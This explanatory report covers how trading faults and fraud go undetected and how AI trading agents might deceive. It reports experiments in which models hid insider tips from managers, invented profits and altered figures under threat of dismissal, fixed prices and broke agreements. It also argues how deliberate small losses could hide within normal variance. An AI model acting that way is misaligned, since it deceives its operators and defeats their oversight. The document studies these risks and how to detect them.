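In 19 markets with human traders, there was typically a huge bubble, with the average price about 21 away from the asset's fundamental value of 14. In markets made up of 20 copies of the same model, the typical gap was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 for GPT-4o. By contrast, Grok-2 produced a bubble followed by a crash, GPT-3.5 pushed the price steadily up, and Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before recovering. When the researchers mixed six models, prices stayed near 14 in two of three markets, but the third had a bubble.

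These results are compatible with those of Wang and Saxena because the traders faced different problems. In the experiment by Henning and colleagues, the instructions gave all the information needed to calculate the share's value. Models that did the sum correctly got the same answer, so anyone who offered to sell below 14 would find many buyers. The agents that saw the fake headline couldn't calculate what the company was worth and didn't know whether the report was true. Nearly all of them guessed the same way, so few were left to buy.

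Real shares are closer to the second case, since nobody can calculate their value exactly. But real markets also include people and older programs that interpret the same headlines differently. How much LLM agents would add to a crash depends on how much of a share's trading they account for, which no public data show.

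## Faulty and altered models that lost money for years

Knight Capital and Citigroup discovered their errors within an hour because the errors produced enormous orders. A faulty model whose orders look normal can run for much longer. At three American investment firms, Two Sigma, AXA Rosenberg and Infinity Q, faults lasted between 21 months and four years.

### Copied forecasts at Two Sigma

Two Sigma is a New York firm that trades on forecasts from many computer models. The researchers who build the models are paid partly based on them. Between November 2021 and August 2023, one researcher, Jian Wu, secretly altered at least 14 models, according to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025). The SEC alleges that he presented these models' forecasts as unique, although his changes had made them effectively copy those of other Two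 Sigma models.

A firm that combines forecasts can make sure each new model adds something by subtracting what the existing models already predict. Suppose the existing models forecast a gain of 0.3% on a share and a new model forecasts 0.4%. After the subtraction, the new model contributes 0.1%, and the combined forecast is 0.4%. A parameter sets how much to subtract. If someone changes it from 1 to 0 after the firm has approved the model, the model contributes the full 0.4%, and the model's author gets credit for other people's forecasts. The combined forecast rises to 0.7%, so the firm buys too many shares.

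When one trading model copies another, risk can rise without changing the average profit. Suppose two independent models each earn $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. Together they average $20 million, and their combined standard deviation is only $28 million because their bad years often don't coincide. If one copies the other, the average stays the same but the standard deviation rises to $40 million. If profits are normally distributed, the chance of a losing year rises from 24% to 31%, a change nobody could detect from two years of results.

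Two Sigma approved models before they traded, but it kept some of their parameters in a database outside the approved code. Wu could write to that database, so he could change how a live model traded without a new review. According to *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Wu also tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release.

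The changes made about $450 million for some of Two Sigma's funds, including some that its employees invest in, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025). Other clients lost about $170 million by the firm's count, or at least $165 million by the SEC's. If both the gains and the losses are measured against what the unaltered models would have earned, the changes added about $280 million overall, and a check of the firm's total profit would have given no reason for concern. The split doesn't show that anyone steered profits to employees, since funds that use the same models in different proportions can have opposite results.

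Two Sigma discovered the changes itself in 2023 and repaid the clients, so the firm bore their loss. But the SEC found that employees had recognised vulnerabilities in the models by March 2019, 32 months before Wu's alleged changes began, and that the firm didn't address them until August 2023. It also found that the firm had failed to supervise Wu. Two Sigma's two advisory companies paid $90 million in penalties, according to InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M* (2025). The case also covered a whistleblower rule, because the companies had required departing employees to state that they had filed no complaint with a government agency.

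Prosecutors say Wu received inflated year-end pay of about $23 million, and that he altered the parameters again to hide his tampering after the firm found it. In a December 2023 filing, Wu denied wrongdoing, called the firm's controls inadequate and blamed a feud between its founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). Two Sigma fired him in 2024. The SEC's findings agree with his criticism of the controls, though weak controls would not excuse deliberate tampering.

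In September 2025 prosecutors announced Wu's indictment for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, and said he was a fugitive. No arrest or trial has been reported since, so the allegations remain unproven.

### Decimals and percentages at AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg, based in California, invested for institutions using a model that picked shares largely without human involvement. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) describes the model's three parts. One program estimated how attractive each company's shares were. Another estimated their risks, including those specific to one company and those common to many, such as the risk of a fall in oil or airline shares. An optimizer then weighed attractiveness against risk and recommended a portfolio.

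In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk program. It supplied some risks as percentages and others as decimals, so the optimizer had to convert the decimals. The two programmers who connected the program to the optimizer made a mistake that prevented this conversion. As a result, the optimizer gave common risks far too little weight.

Suppose a portfolio holds equal amounts of 100 companies, all in one industry. Each company has a specific risk of 30%, measured as a standard deviation, and the industry has a risk of 20%. The specific risks largely cancel out across 100 companies, leaving 30%/√100 = 3%, but the industry risk remains. The portfolio's total risk is

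√(3² + 20²) = 20.2%.

If the optimizer receives the industry risk as 0.2 and treats it as a percentage, it calculates

√(3² + 0.2²) = 3.0%.

With the wrong figure, spreading the money across industries barely improves the optimizer's objective. A similar mix-up of units disabled the position limit in Zhang's trading agent.

The error made portfolios riskier, but it didn't affect the program that estimated how attractive the shares were. Whether a client lost money depended on how the overweighted industries performed. The SEC found that the error harmed 608 of 1,421 client portfolios, and some of the other 813 may have gained from it.

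Account statements don't show how much of a loss came from such an error. To estimate this, the consulting firm Cornerstone Research calculated how much extra exposure to common risks each portfolio might have had each month, and how much that exposure had changed its return. For example, if a $50 million portfolio had 4% too much of its money in banks, and banks trailed its other holdings by 10% that month, the error cost about $200,000. Cornerstone also allowed for the growth this lost money would have had in later months. Its total of $216,806,864 is an estimate, although it is given to the dollar.

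Nobody independent had checked the programmers' code, and the firm's simulations before the launch did not reveal the mistake. An employee found it in June 2009, when he compared the next version of the risk program with the one in use and got unexpected results. He wanted to fix it immediately, but Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, told the staff who knew to keep quiet and wait for the new version, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011).

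| Date | What happened at AXA Rosenberg |
|---|---|
| April 2007 | The faulty code goes into use |
| Late June 2009 | An employee reports the error, and Rosenberg orders silence |
| Early September 2009 | Staff admit the error to a London team that is investigating clients' complaints |
| September 24, 2009 | A committee approves the correction for American portfolios, but some members don't know that it corrects an error |
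| Late October and early November 2009 | The firm corrects the other portfolios |
| Late November 2009 | An employee tells the global chief executive |
| March 31, 2010 | The firm tells SEC examiners, who have just arrived for an inspection |
| April 15, 2010 | The firm tells its clients |

Before the firm found the error, clients had complained that their portfolios held too much of certain industries and were performing poorly. After finding the error, the firm still told one client that market volatility was to blame, a plausible excuse so soon after the financial crisis. In October 2009 a director asked about the model's performance, and Rosenberg answered that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes.

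The firm's policy required staff to report any breakdown in risk controls that lost $25,000 or more to senior management. This breakdown lost more than 8,000 times that amount. But only Rosenberg and a small group of long-serving employees had full access to the code, and none of them had compliance duties. Robert Khuzami, then the SEC's head of enforcement, said that such firms often isolate their models from compliance and risk staff, according to Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg pays $242m over quant coding cock-up and cover-up*. Rosenberg's standing also made him hard to overrule. Larcker and Tayan (2013), who studied the firm's governance, argue that a board must balance deference to a founder's expertise with objective oversight. One senior executive argued for telling the chief executive, and the SEC (2012) later credited him for his cooperation.

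AXA Rosenberg repaid the $217 million and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. Neither admitted or denied the findings. The SEC called these its first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model.

### Edited valuations at Infinity Q

Infinity Q, a New York firm, ran a mutual fund and a hedge fund that together reported about $3 billion in assets in 2021. Its founder altered a program that calculated the value of the funds' existing positions, not one that chose trades, so the alteration hid losses from investors.

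Many of the positions were variance swaps, private contracts that pay the buyer if a price swings more than agreed. The payout depends on the gap between actual and agreed variance, which is the square of volatility. A corridor variance swap counts only days on which an index stays within a set range, so a wider range makes it more valuable to the buyer. These swaps had no readily available market price, so someone had to calculate their value every day for the mutual fund.

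Infinity Q told investors that an independent service valued its holdings. Bloomberg ran the service and let customers edit the code of some custom models. The SEC (2022) alleged in a civil complaint that James Velissaris, the founder and chief investment officer, used this access to inflate values from at least February 2017 to February 2021.

One of the swaps counted days on which a European share index was above 2,333.8 and below 3,667.4. Velissaris changed the "and" in the code to "or". Any index level meets at least one of those conditions, so every day now counted. The change added about $5 million to the swap's value. Such edits were easy to miss because the main screen still displayed the terms entered there, and a user had to open a separate window to see the code.

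Other edits produced impossible figures. The formula for annual variance multiplies daily variance by the number of business days in a year, normally about 252. Velissaris raised this number to as much as 430 in some models, which increased the variance by up to 71%. The mutual fund also reported values for some swaps that could be correct only if volatility were negative.

At the end of March 2020, during the pandemic market turmoil, the mutual fund reported a gain of 8.95% for the year so far, while its benchmark had lost 8.98%. The apparent gain attracted hundreds of millions of dollars in new investment. By September, the two funds had overstated their value by more than $1 billion, according to the SEC.

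When a fund overstates its value, losses move from investors who leave to those who stay. Suppose ten investors have equal shares in a fund that is worth $100 million but reports $150 million. Two of them leave and take $15 million each. The remaining eight now share $70 million, or $8.75 million each, instead of the $10 million each would have had if the fund had reported its true value. New investors also lose, because they pay too much for their shares.

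Infinity Q eventually sold the swaps for hundreds of millions of dollars less than their reported value, and investors bore the loss, according to *Founder And Former Chief Investment Officer Of Infinity Q Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Velissaris pleaded guilty to securities fraud in November 2022. The SEC calculated that he had received at least $26.9 million in undeserved fees since 2019.

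Several people had seen signs of trouble. In April 2018 the company that calculated the mutual fund's daily value pointed out that Infinity Q could still change inputs to some valuations, but accepted the arrangement. In December 2019 Infinity Q's compliance chief told Velissaris that a trading partner's values for the swaps differed substantially from the funds' own. Trading partners also demanded tens of millions of dollars in extra cash because they valued the swaps lower than the funds did. The SEC later charged Scott Lindell, a member of Infinity Q's valuation committee, with failing to respond properly to several such warnings.

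The funds' own figures were inconsistent too. In November 2020 the mutual fund valued its half of one swap at $8.5 million, while the hedge fund valued the other half at $10.7 million.

The SEC had begun an inquiry in May 2020. In January 2021 its staff obtained read-only access to the funds' positions in the pricing service and noticed the "or". When they changed it back to "and" in a simulation, the swap's value fell by about $5 million. Infinity Q removed Velissaris the next month.

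### Checks that depended on the suspect

All three firms had checks, but the checks relied too much on the model or person they were meant to test. Two Sigma approved models that Wu had allegedly tested on misleading data, and then let him change them. At Infinity Q, the outside company took its values from the pricing service that Velissaris controlled. The auditor recalculated some of the swaps' values but used contract documents that Velissaris had forged, so the results appeared to confirm his figures.

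AXA Rosenberg's simulations failed for a different reason. The error could leave a simulated portfolio with a normal return, so testing returns alone might not have revealed it. Comparing each portfolio's industry weights with its benchmark's would have been more useful and would not have needed the risk program. The clients in effect made this comparison when they complained.

The delays after the warnings also had different causes. Rosenberg and Velissaris knew what was wrong and hid it. At Two Sigma, employees had identified a weakness before anyone is alleged to have exploited it, so ignoring it may have seemed harmless for years. Poor results were little help in detecting the problems, since a few poor years can easily be bad luck.

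### Similar faults in AI systems

People caused and hid the faults in all three cases. None of the programs had a goal of its own, so the cases are not evidence that AI agents would hide losses or file false reports.

AI trading systems can have the same technical weaknesses. An AI agent that can edit a live model's settings could accidentally make the kind of change that Wu allegedly made on purpose, and an agent that writes code can confuse decimals with percentages. A learning program could also copy forecasts without intent to deceive. If its reward depends only on accuracy, it gets the same reward for repeating another model's good forecast as for finding something new. An agent that calculates the value of its own positions would have the same control over its reported results as Velissaris had.

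The motives and deterrents are harder to apply to AI agents. Wu allegedly wanted higher pay, and Velissaris collected fees on inflated values. An AI agent receives neither, and the threat of a fine or prison sentence deters its owner, not the program. At AXA Rosenberg, several employees understood the error, and one of them eventually told the chief executive. A firm that has AI agents both build and check its models may have no employee who understands the code well enough to recognize and report an error.

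## Whether AI agents hide losses or lose money on purpose

Even without a bonus to protect, an AI agent could mislead the person whose money it trades. Suppose an account falls from $100,000 to $90,000. If the agent reports a $5,000 gain to the account's owner, it has misreported its results. If it recovers the money by trading on a stolen company report, it has broken rules to make money, and the owner is better off until a regulator finds out. If it made losing trades so that someone else would get the $10,000, it has lost money on purpose.

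A deliberate loss is much harder to prove than a false report or the use of a forbidden tip, because it depends on why the agent traded. Anyone with the broker's statement can prove that a report was false, and the record of trades and messages can show that an agent used a forbidden tip. Researchers have produced false reports and rule-breaking many times in simulations, but the case that agents lose money on purpose rests mostly on argument.

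### GPT-4 and the insider tip

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which three researchers at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-4 the role of an investment manager at an invented firm. The model received an insider tip, traded on it and then reported the trade to its manager without mentioning the tip. Nobody had told it to lie. The researchers also varied its instructions, from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging insider trading. This substantially changed the rate of insider trading, although the pressure to perform remained.

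A researcher who worked on *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024), a Bank of Italy paper, tried to reproduce the result but at first could not get a model to make the insider trade. The team later succeeded. The paper tested whether models would break financial rules, but not whether they would lie about it. It found OpenAI's o1-preview more resistant than the others.

Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, ran the scenario on seven models that anyone can download, from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. The public recommendation is to hold a company's shares, but the agent learns privately that the company is about to merge. It decides whether to trade and explains its decision to its manager, who then asks directly whether it knew about the merger. The researchers ran each model 100 times on every combination of four sets of instructions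 and five kinds of pressure. They also compared single agents with teams of three.

| Share of runs with an insider trade | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Existential threat | 41.5% | 95.6% |
| Low risk of being caught | 45.4% | 67.5% |
| High risk of being caught | 22.1% | 61.5% |
| All five kinds of pressure | 35.4% | 68.2% |

After an insider trade, both single agents and teams hid the tip in about 91% of their reports. When the manager asked directly, at least 96% of those that had hidden it kept up the deception. So teams lied more often mainly because they made more insider trades. Single agents traded on the tip and kept lying about it in 7% of runs when told to behave ethically, and in 60% when told to be ruthless.

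Teams and single agents may have behaved differently partly because of their job descriptions. One member of each team was assigned to pass on public and private market signals, which is close to an instruction to share the tip. Training on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading, cut sustained lying by single agents from 31% of all runs to 16%, and a second stage of training cut it to 6%.

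### Lying or playing a part

A model that lies in a story about an insider trader may only be continuing the story. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) makes this objection to several well-known tests, including Apollo's. It contrasts a poker player, who bluffs to influence what the opponent believes, with a stick insect, which deceives predators without doing anything, and a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. To show that a model resembles the poker player, researchers have to change what the other party knows and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

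Shkolnikov did this with two 2026 models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so he could measure how strongly each model leaned towards denying the tip. When the manager didn't already know about the tip, the lean towards denial was 33 percentage points stronger in Gemma and 13 points stronger in Qwen. This is evidence that the models' answers depended on whether they could mislead the manager.

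The effect depended strongly on how he phrased the question. With positive wording it was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen, but with negative wording it was 8 points and 1 point. Shkolnikov also compared models that had a motive to hide the tip with models that he had told to hide it. The instruction raised the preference for hiding it by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. A motive alone therefore had much less influence than an instruction, and the researcher had supplied the motive too.

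These are small models by late-2026 standards. Some evidence on stronger ones comes from *Four Bridges* (2026), a game in which one agent knows which room is deadly and can warn the others, stay silent or lure them in. GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the others in 6% of its runs, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 deceived them in every run. Other GPT models reached 90%, so one model's rate is a poor guide to another's, even when both come from the same company. Tricking other players in a game is also very different from lying to an employer about money.

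### False profits under threat of dismissal

In Apollo's scenario, the agent hides the reason for a profit. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, tested whether an agent would hide a loss. They invented a company and told each model that it kept the company's accounts, and that the board would replace the model if the company made losses in consecutive years. For each year, the model read the raw figures, calculated the profit and reported it to the board. The company made money in 2020 and 2021 and lost money in the next three years. Each of the four models went through the five years five times.

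| Share of reports with a false profit | 2020 and 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 80% |

In 2024 the company lost $4.6 million. In the examples Lu and colleagues print, the models instead reported profits of between $11,000 and $1.4 million. In many of these runs they also changed the raw figures. When asked afterwards, GLM-4.5 admitted what it had done and the other three denied it. The researchers then added a warning that unfair conduct would also lead to dismissal. GLM-4.5 stopped inventing profits and Qwen invented them in only one run of five, but DeepSeek still did so in four and Gemini in all five.

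The percentages are imprecise. A rate of 80% means four runs out of five, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. The years within a run also aren't independent, because each run was one continuous conversation. A model that had invented a profit for 2022 would have contradicted itself if it had reported honestly in 2023.

The set-up also pushed the models towards cheating. The opening instructions included a note marked as secret, which said that nobody would monitor what the agent did to the raw data. A model could easily take this as a cue to play a dishonest accountant. Every model also received the threat of dismissal, so the experiment can't show how many would have reported a false profit without it.

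A second test by Lu and colleagues shows how much a test's format can affect its results. It consists of 1,000 written dilemmas in which an AI system can save itself by causing harm. The researchers asked each model for one thought to show to users and an inner thought that nobody would see. Llama-3.1-8B chose the harmful option in 46% of its inner thoughts, but in only 4% of cases when it had to give a single decision. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 26% and 8%. Asking for a secret thought seems to have caused many of the harmful choices.

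### A year of running vending machines

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had more freedom to make their own decisions. Thirteen leading models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year, usually four at a time. Each business started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee and closed if it failed to pay for ten days in a row. The instructions were to run the business profitably and included nothing about honesty.

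The agents sent each other 2,583 emails, and 12.6% of these contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices. The study didn't detect an increase in such emails when revenue was falling, so it didn't show that financial trouble makes agents dishonest. The estimated odds of a misleading email were 15% lower after three days of falling revenue, but the uncertainty range was from 72% lower to more than twice as high. Only 196 emails came from agents with enough sales history for this test, so it could have missed a sizeable effect.

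Low stock had a clearer effect, raising the odds by 58%. An agent short of goods needs help from its rivals, which gives it a reason to mislead them, but it may also be busy and careless. The effect shrank to 36% and 31% when two other language models classified the emails, and neither figure was statistically significant.

About two-thirds of the misleading emails were false statements of fact, such as telling a supplier or rival about a payment that never happened. The agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their own bank records, and in 73% of cases the agent had looked at those records within the past simulated day. The agents may have been lying or confused. Li, Acquisti and colleagues searched summaries of the agents' reasoning for evidence of intent. They found it in 33 of the 218 misleading emails that had such summaries, mostly proposals to fix prices.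 They found none in the 131 false statements of fact, although a summary can leave out part of a model's reasoning.

The emails went to other businesses, not to the agents' owners, so these results don't contradict the false profits in *Survive at All Costs*. But the results weaken the idea that an agent starts lying whenever its business gets into trouble.

There is stronger evidence that agents break rules to make money. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School studied the same kind of simulation and found agents that refused to give customers refunds and agreed on prices. Soltes told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that this was "deliberately done by agents to maximize profitability". He and Jung examined individual examples, while Li, Acquisti and colleagues counted cases across all the emails. Some misconduct could therefore be deliberate even if most false statements are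 mistakes.

Newer models behave similarly. Vending Times (2026) describes a contest in which Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, and broke 11 agreements with its competitors. GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it, which cheated its rivals but helped their customers. In all these cases the agents broke rules or promises to make money for the business, not to lose it.

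### What a manager's reviews left out

An agent can also mislead without saying anything false. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, simulated a trading firm with a founder, a manager and two traders, all played by the model Llama-3.3-70B. The traders reported their positions to the manager, who couldn't see their actual holdings. The manager then wrote each trader a short review and divided a fixed amount of capital between the two traders. Only the founder's messages to the manager varied, from calm to threatening.

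When those messages tied capital or standing to performance, the average split went from about 64–36 to 71–29. The manager hardly ever mentioned this in its reviews, and only 0.3% of them contained an explicit threat to a trader's capital. In one case the manager cut a trader's capital by a fifth while thanking it for its contribution. Anyone who read only the reviews could have missed how much more harshly the manager was treating the weaker trader.

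The founder's messages had five levels of strength, and the fourth accounted for much of the change in the split. Without it, the difference was barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers found threats by searching for set phrases, and noticed three threats of dismissal that the search had missed. In 224 cases, a review was clearly positive or negative and the trader's capital changed. The review matched the direction of that change in 153 of them. So the manager's reviews were incomplete, but there is little sign that it was trying to deceive anyone.

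The traders were surprisingly honest. They misreported their positions in 4 of 1,200 decisions in the version where a false report could win them more capital, and in 23 in the version where it could gain them nothing. An agent that lied for gain would show the reverse pattern, although it isn't clear that lying would have benefited the traders in this firm. Onyame and colleagues also tested the same Llama model, along with six others. As a group, those seven models hid the tip after nine in ten insider trades. A model may report honestly when it has no misconduct to hide.

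### The argument for deliberate losses

An AI agent might lose its operator's money on purpose so that another party gets it, such as a person it favours or another AI system. It might want to harm the operator, perhaps because it objects to what the operator does. Or it might want to stop trading, and expect that poor results will get it moved to other work. Smith and colleagues mention a similar worry, that a model could deliberately do badly on a test because it expects this to get it deployed.

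Lu and colleagues tried to make AI agents want to survive. An agent that expects to be dismissed after a loss has a reason to avoid losses or hide them. Their experiment therefore supports the concern about false reports but not the concern about deliberate losses.

The argument is most persuasive on how much ordinary trading results vary. Suppose a $10 million fund typically ends the year $1 million above or below its average result. If an agent gives away $100,000 a year, the loss is only a tenth of that variation, and no single year will look unusual. Individual trades may not look suspicious either, since honest forecasts are often wrong and a language model can produce a sensible reason for almost any trade. Foster and Young's proof that an unskilled manager can copy a skilled one's returns points to the same weakness in judging anyone by returns alone.

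The same variation makes it easy to suspect an innocent agent. Suppose one of 1,000 agents loses money on purpose every year, and 40% of the others lose money in a given year through bad luck or bad forecasts. About 401 agents will lose money that year, 400 of them innocently, so a loss alone is almost no evidence of intent.

### What shows up in the account

A trading agent can misreport a loss, but it normally can't change the broker's record of it. The accounting agent in *Survive at All Costs*, by contrast, could change the figures that its own report was based on. An owner who checks a trading agent's report against the broker's records will see the loss and can stop the agent without first working out its motive.

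An account statement shows what an agent lost but not what it could have earned. If an agent could have made 12% but gives away part of the profit and makes 8%, the account still grows. The alleged tampering at Two Sigma likewise raised the firm's total profit while some clients lost money.

An agent would also have difficulty enriching a particular party in a busy market, where it can't choose who takes the other side of its trades. The money would mostly go to market makers and other strangers. To benefit one party, the agent would have to trade with that party repeatedly, and the broker's or exchange's records would show the pattern. An agent that was only trying to harm its operator or get out of trading wouldn't have this problem, because it wouldn't matter who received the money.

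None of these experiments tested whether an agent would lose money on purpose. Shkolnikov came closest with a variation in which he told the models that the trader's gains were fictional and that he was scoring the models' performance separately. In one version, denying the tip protected the trader's gains but lowered the model's score. The models' preferences shifted towards the score by about 5 percentage points in Gemma and 8 in Qwen, so they gave some weight to a goal that conflicted with the portfolio's profit. But Shkolnikov had supplied that goal, the effect was small, and giving up the gains meant telling the truth.

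The live losses at Knight Capital and Citigroup had ordinary causes. The closest case to a suspicious transfer is the gift that the agent Lobstar Wilde made to a stranger. Its builder traced the gift to a mistake, but the transaction alone could have looked deliberate.

A better experiment would change only who gains from a losing trade, much as Shkolnikov changed what the manager knew. The agent would see the same prices, news and instructions each time, but would trade sometimes with a stranger and sometimes with a party it might favour. If it lost more to the favoured party over many runs, bad luck and poor forecasting would not explain the difference. The instructions would also have to avoid any hint of a betrayal plot, or the agent might again just be acting out a role.

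## How long a slow loss takes to detect

A small, steady loss can look the same in an account whether it comes from a bad forecast, a coding error or an agent that gives money away. How long the loss takes to detect depends on how large it is compared with the usual variation in results, and on how often new results arrive.

### The number of results needed

Suppose a trading desk's daily profit has a standard deviation of *s*, and a fault lowers the profit by *d* every day. The desk's owner averages the profits of *n* days and compares the average with what the desk normally earns in a day. If daily profits are independent, this average has a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*, so it varies less as *n* grows.

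The owner can make two mistakes. A healthy desk may have bad luck and cause a false alarm, and a faulty desk may have good luck and escape notice. To limit false alarms to 5%, the owner acts only if the average is at least 1.645 of its standard deviations below normal. To catch 80% of real faults, the fault must push the typical average another 0.842 standard deviations below that alarm level. Statisticians call the 80% the power of the test. The two distances together must equal *d*, which gives

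*n* = ((*z_a* + *z_b*) × *s*/*d*)²,

where *z_a* is 1.645 and *z_b* is 0.842. A stricter owner might want 1% false alarms and 90% power. WISE's *Power*, a statistics tutorial from Claremont Graduate University, gives values of 2.326 and 1.282 for that case, which roughly doubles the number of results needed.

If the desk's daily profit has a standard deviation of $1 million and the fault costs $20,000 a day, *s*/*d* is 50. Even with the looser settings, the owner needs about 15,500 trading days, or 61 years, to detect the fault, which will have cost about $309 million by then.

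Smaller faults cost more in total before the test detects them. A fault of $10,000 a day takes four times as long to find, 245 years instead of 61, so the desk loses twice as much. No desk trades the same way for even 61 years, so in practice nobody would find either fault from daily profits. If an agent gives away $100,000 a year from a fund whose annual result varies by $1 million, detecting the loss from annual results would take 618 years.

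### The same fault measured trade by trade

Now suppose the desk makes 50,000 trades a day and the fault costs $0.40 on each, which is again $20,000 a day. The owner computes a one-minute mark-out for every trade, and these mark-outs have a standard deviation of $20. The ratio *s*/*d* is still 50, so the owner still needs about 15,500 results, but the desk produces that many in about a third of a day. By then the fault has cost about $6,200.

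The test is faster mainly because a mark-out excludes later price moves on positions the desk still holds, which cause most of the variation in profit. If the mark-outs are independent, their daily total has a standard deviation of about $4,500, compared with $1 million for the desk's profit.

Real trades are seldom independent, though. When the market drops, everything the desk has just bought gets a poor mark-out at the same time. If each pair of trades on the same day has a correlation of just 1%, the standard deviation of the daily total rises to about $100,000. Detection then takes about 155 trading days instead of a third of a day, by which time the desk has lost $3.1 million. An owner who treats 50,000 correlated trades as independent will also get far more false alarms than the intended 5%.

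The calculation also assumes that the owner knows the normal average. If the owner has to estimate it from an earlier period of the same length, each period needs twice as many trades. If the fault has existed since the program's first day, there is no fault-free period to compare with.

Finally, one-minute mark-outs only detect losses that appear within a minute. Some informed traders know things that take an hour to show up in the price, and one-minute mark-outs will show a gain on trades with them. One-hour mark-outs would detect the loss, but the variance of price moves grows roughly in proportion to time, so the owner would need about 60 times as many trades. Collecting them would take more than 18 days of trading, and longer in practice, because mark-outs that cover the same hour are correlated.

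### How long a track record has to be

An LLM agent that trades a few times a week doesn't produce thousands of mark-outs. Its owner mostly has its returns, and wants to know when they are good enough to trust. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, worked out the minimum track record length, which is the number of returns needed to show that a strategy's Sharpe ratio is above some chosen level:

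minimum length = 1 + [1 − skewness × *SR* + ¼(kurtosis − 1) × *SR*²] × [1.645/(*SR* − *SR**)]².

*SR* is the measured Sharpe ratio per period, *SR** is the level to beat, and 1.645 again corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate. The first bracket is larger for strategies with occasional large losses, so the wait is longer for them. The deflated Sharpe ratio includes a similar adjustment.

*The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) estimates that, with normally distributed daily returns, it takes 2.7 years to show that a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 has a true ratio above zero, and 10.8 years if the annual ratio is 0.5. Occasional large losses can more than double the wait. In one example, a fund with an annual ratio of 1.59, a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10 needs 35 months of returns, while a fund with the same ratio and normal returns needs 15.

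The wait also grows very quickly as the gap between *SR* and *SR** narrows. An index of quantitative hedge funds in the same presentation had a ratio of 0.506. It would take 11.4 years to show that its true ratio was above zero, and more than 77,000 years to show that it was above 0.5.

These lengths are too short for planning, because they assume that the strategy's measured ratio equals its true one. Half of all strategies with a true ratio of 1 will measure lower by bad luck, so only about half will pass after 2.7 years. Such a strategy needs 6.2 years to have an 80% chance of passing. This chance is the test's power, and López de Prado and colleagues list ignoring it as one of five common errors. The formula also has no separate term for the clustering of calm and turbulent days. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues,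 2026) includes this effect when calculating the error of the Sharpe ratio.

A long record can also hide a recent failure. Suppose a strategy has a ratio of 1 for five years and then earns only the risk-free rate for two more. Its ratio over the seven years is 0.71, which still passes the test against zero.

Many owners watch the drawdown instead, but healthy strategies can have long ones. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, calculated that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has a 5% chance of being in a drawdown of seven years or more at the end of ten years. For a strategy with a ratio of 1, there is a 5% chance that the drawdown has lasted about 2.1 years or more. If an owner uses 2.1 years as the alarm threshold, a strategy with a ratio of zero still has about a 30% chance of being below it at the end of ten years.

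These figures assume normally distributed, independent returns. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (Landolfi, 2026) simulated strategies with the same Sharpe ratio and volatility but with lopsided returns, extreme days or clusters of volatility. Drawdown depth and recovery time changed by different amounts, so warnings based on a single table of limits will be wrong for many strategies.

### Adding up small shortfalls

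An owner who repeats a 5% test every day will sooner or later get a false alarm from a perfectly healthy desk. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, suits continuous monitoring better. After each result, the owner updates a running total:

new sum = max(0, old sum + normal result − actual result − allowance).

Each day, the monitor takes the amount by which profit fell short of normal, subtracts an allowance, and adds the result to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, it is reset to zero, and if it passes a threshold, an alarm goes off. The allowance is half the drop in daily profit that the owner wants to detect. Suppose a program normally earns $100 a day and the owner wants to notice a fall to $60, so the allowance is $20. A first day with a profit of $70 is $30 short, which brings the sum to $10. A second day at $50 brings it to $40. A third day at $130 would take it to −$10, so it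 is reset to zero.

While the program is working normally, the allowance keeps pulling the sum towards zero. If a fault persists, the average shortfall exceeds the allowance and the sum rises. Because the sum can't go below zero, five good years can't offset a new loss. A drawdown is the same kind of sum with the normal result and the allowance both set to zero. *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture (Bourazas, 2026), cites a proof that no other test with the same rate of false alarms detects a loss of the chosen size faster.

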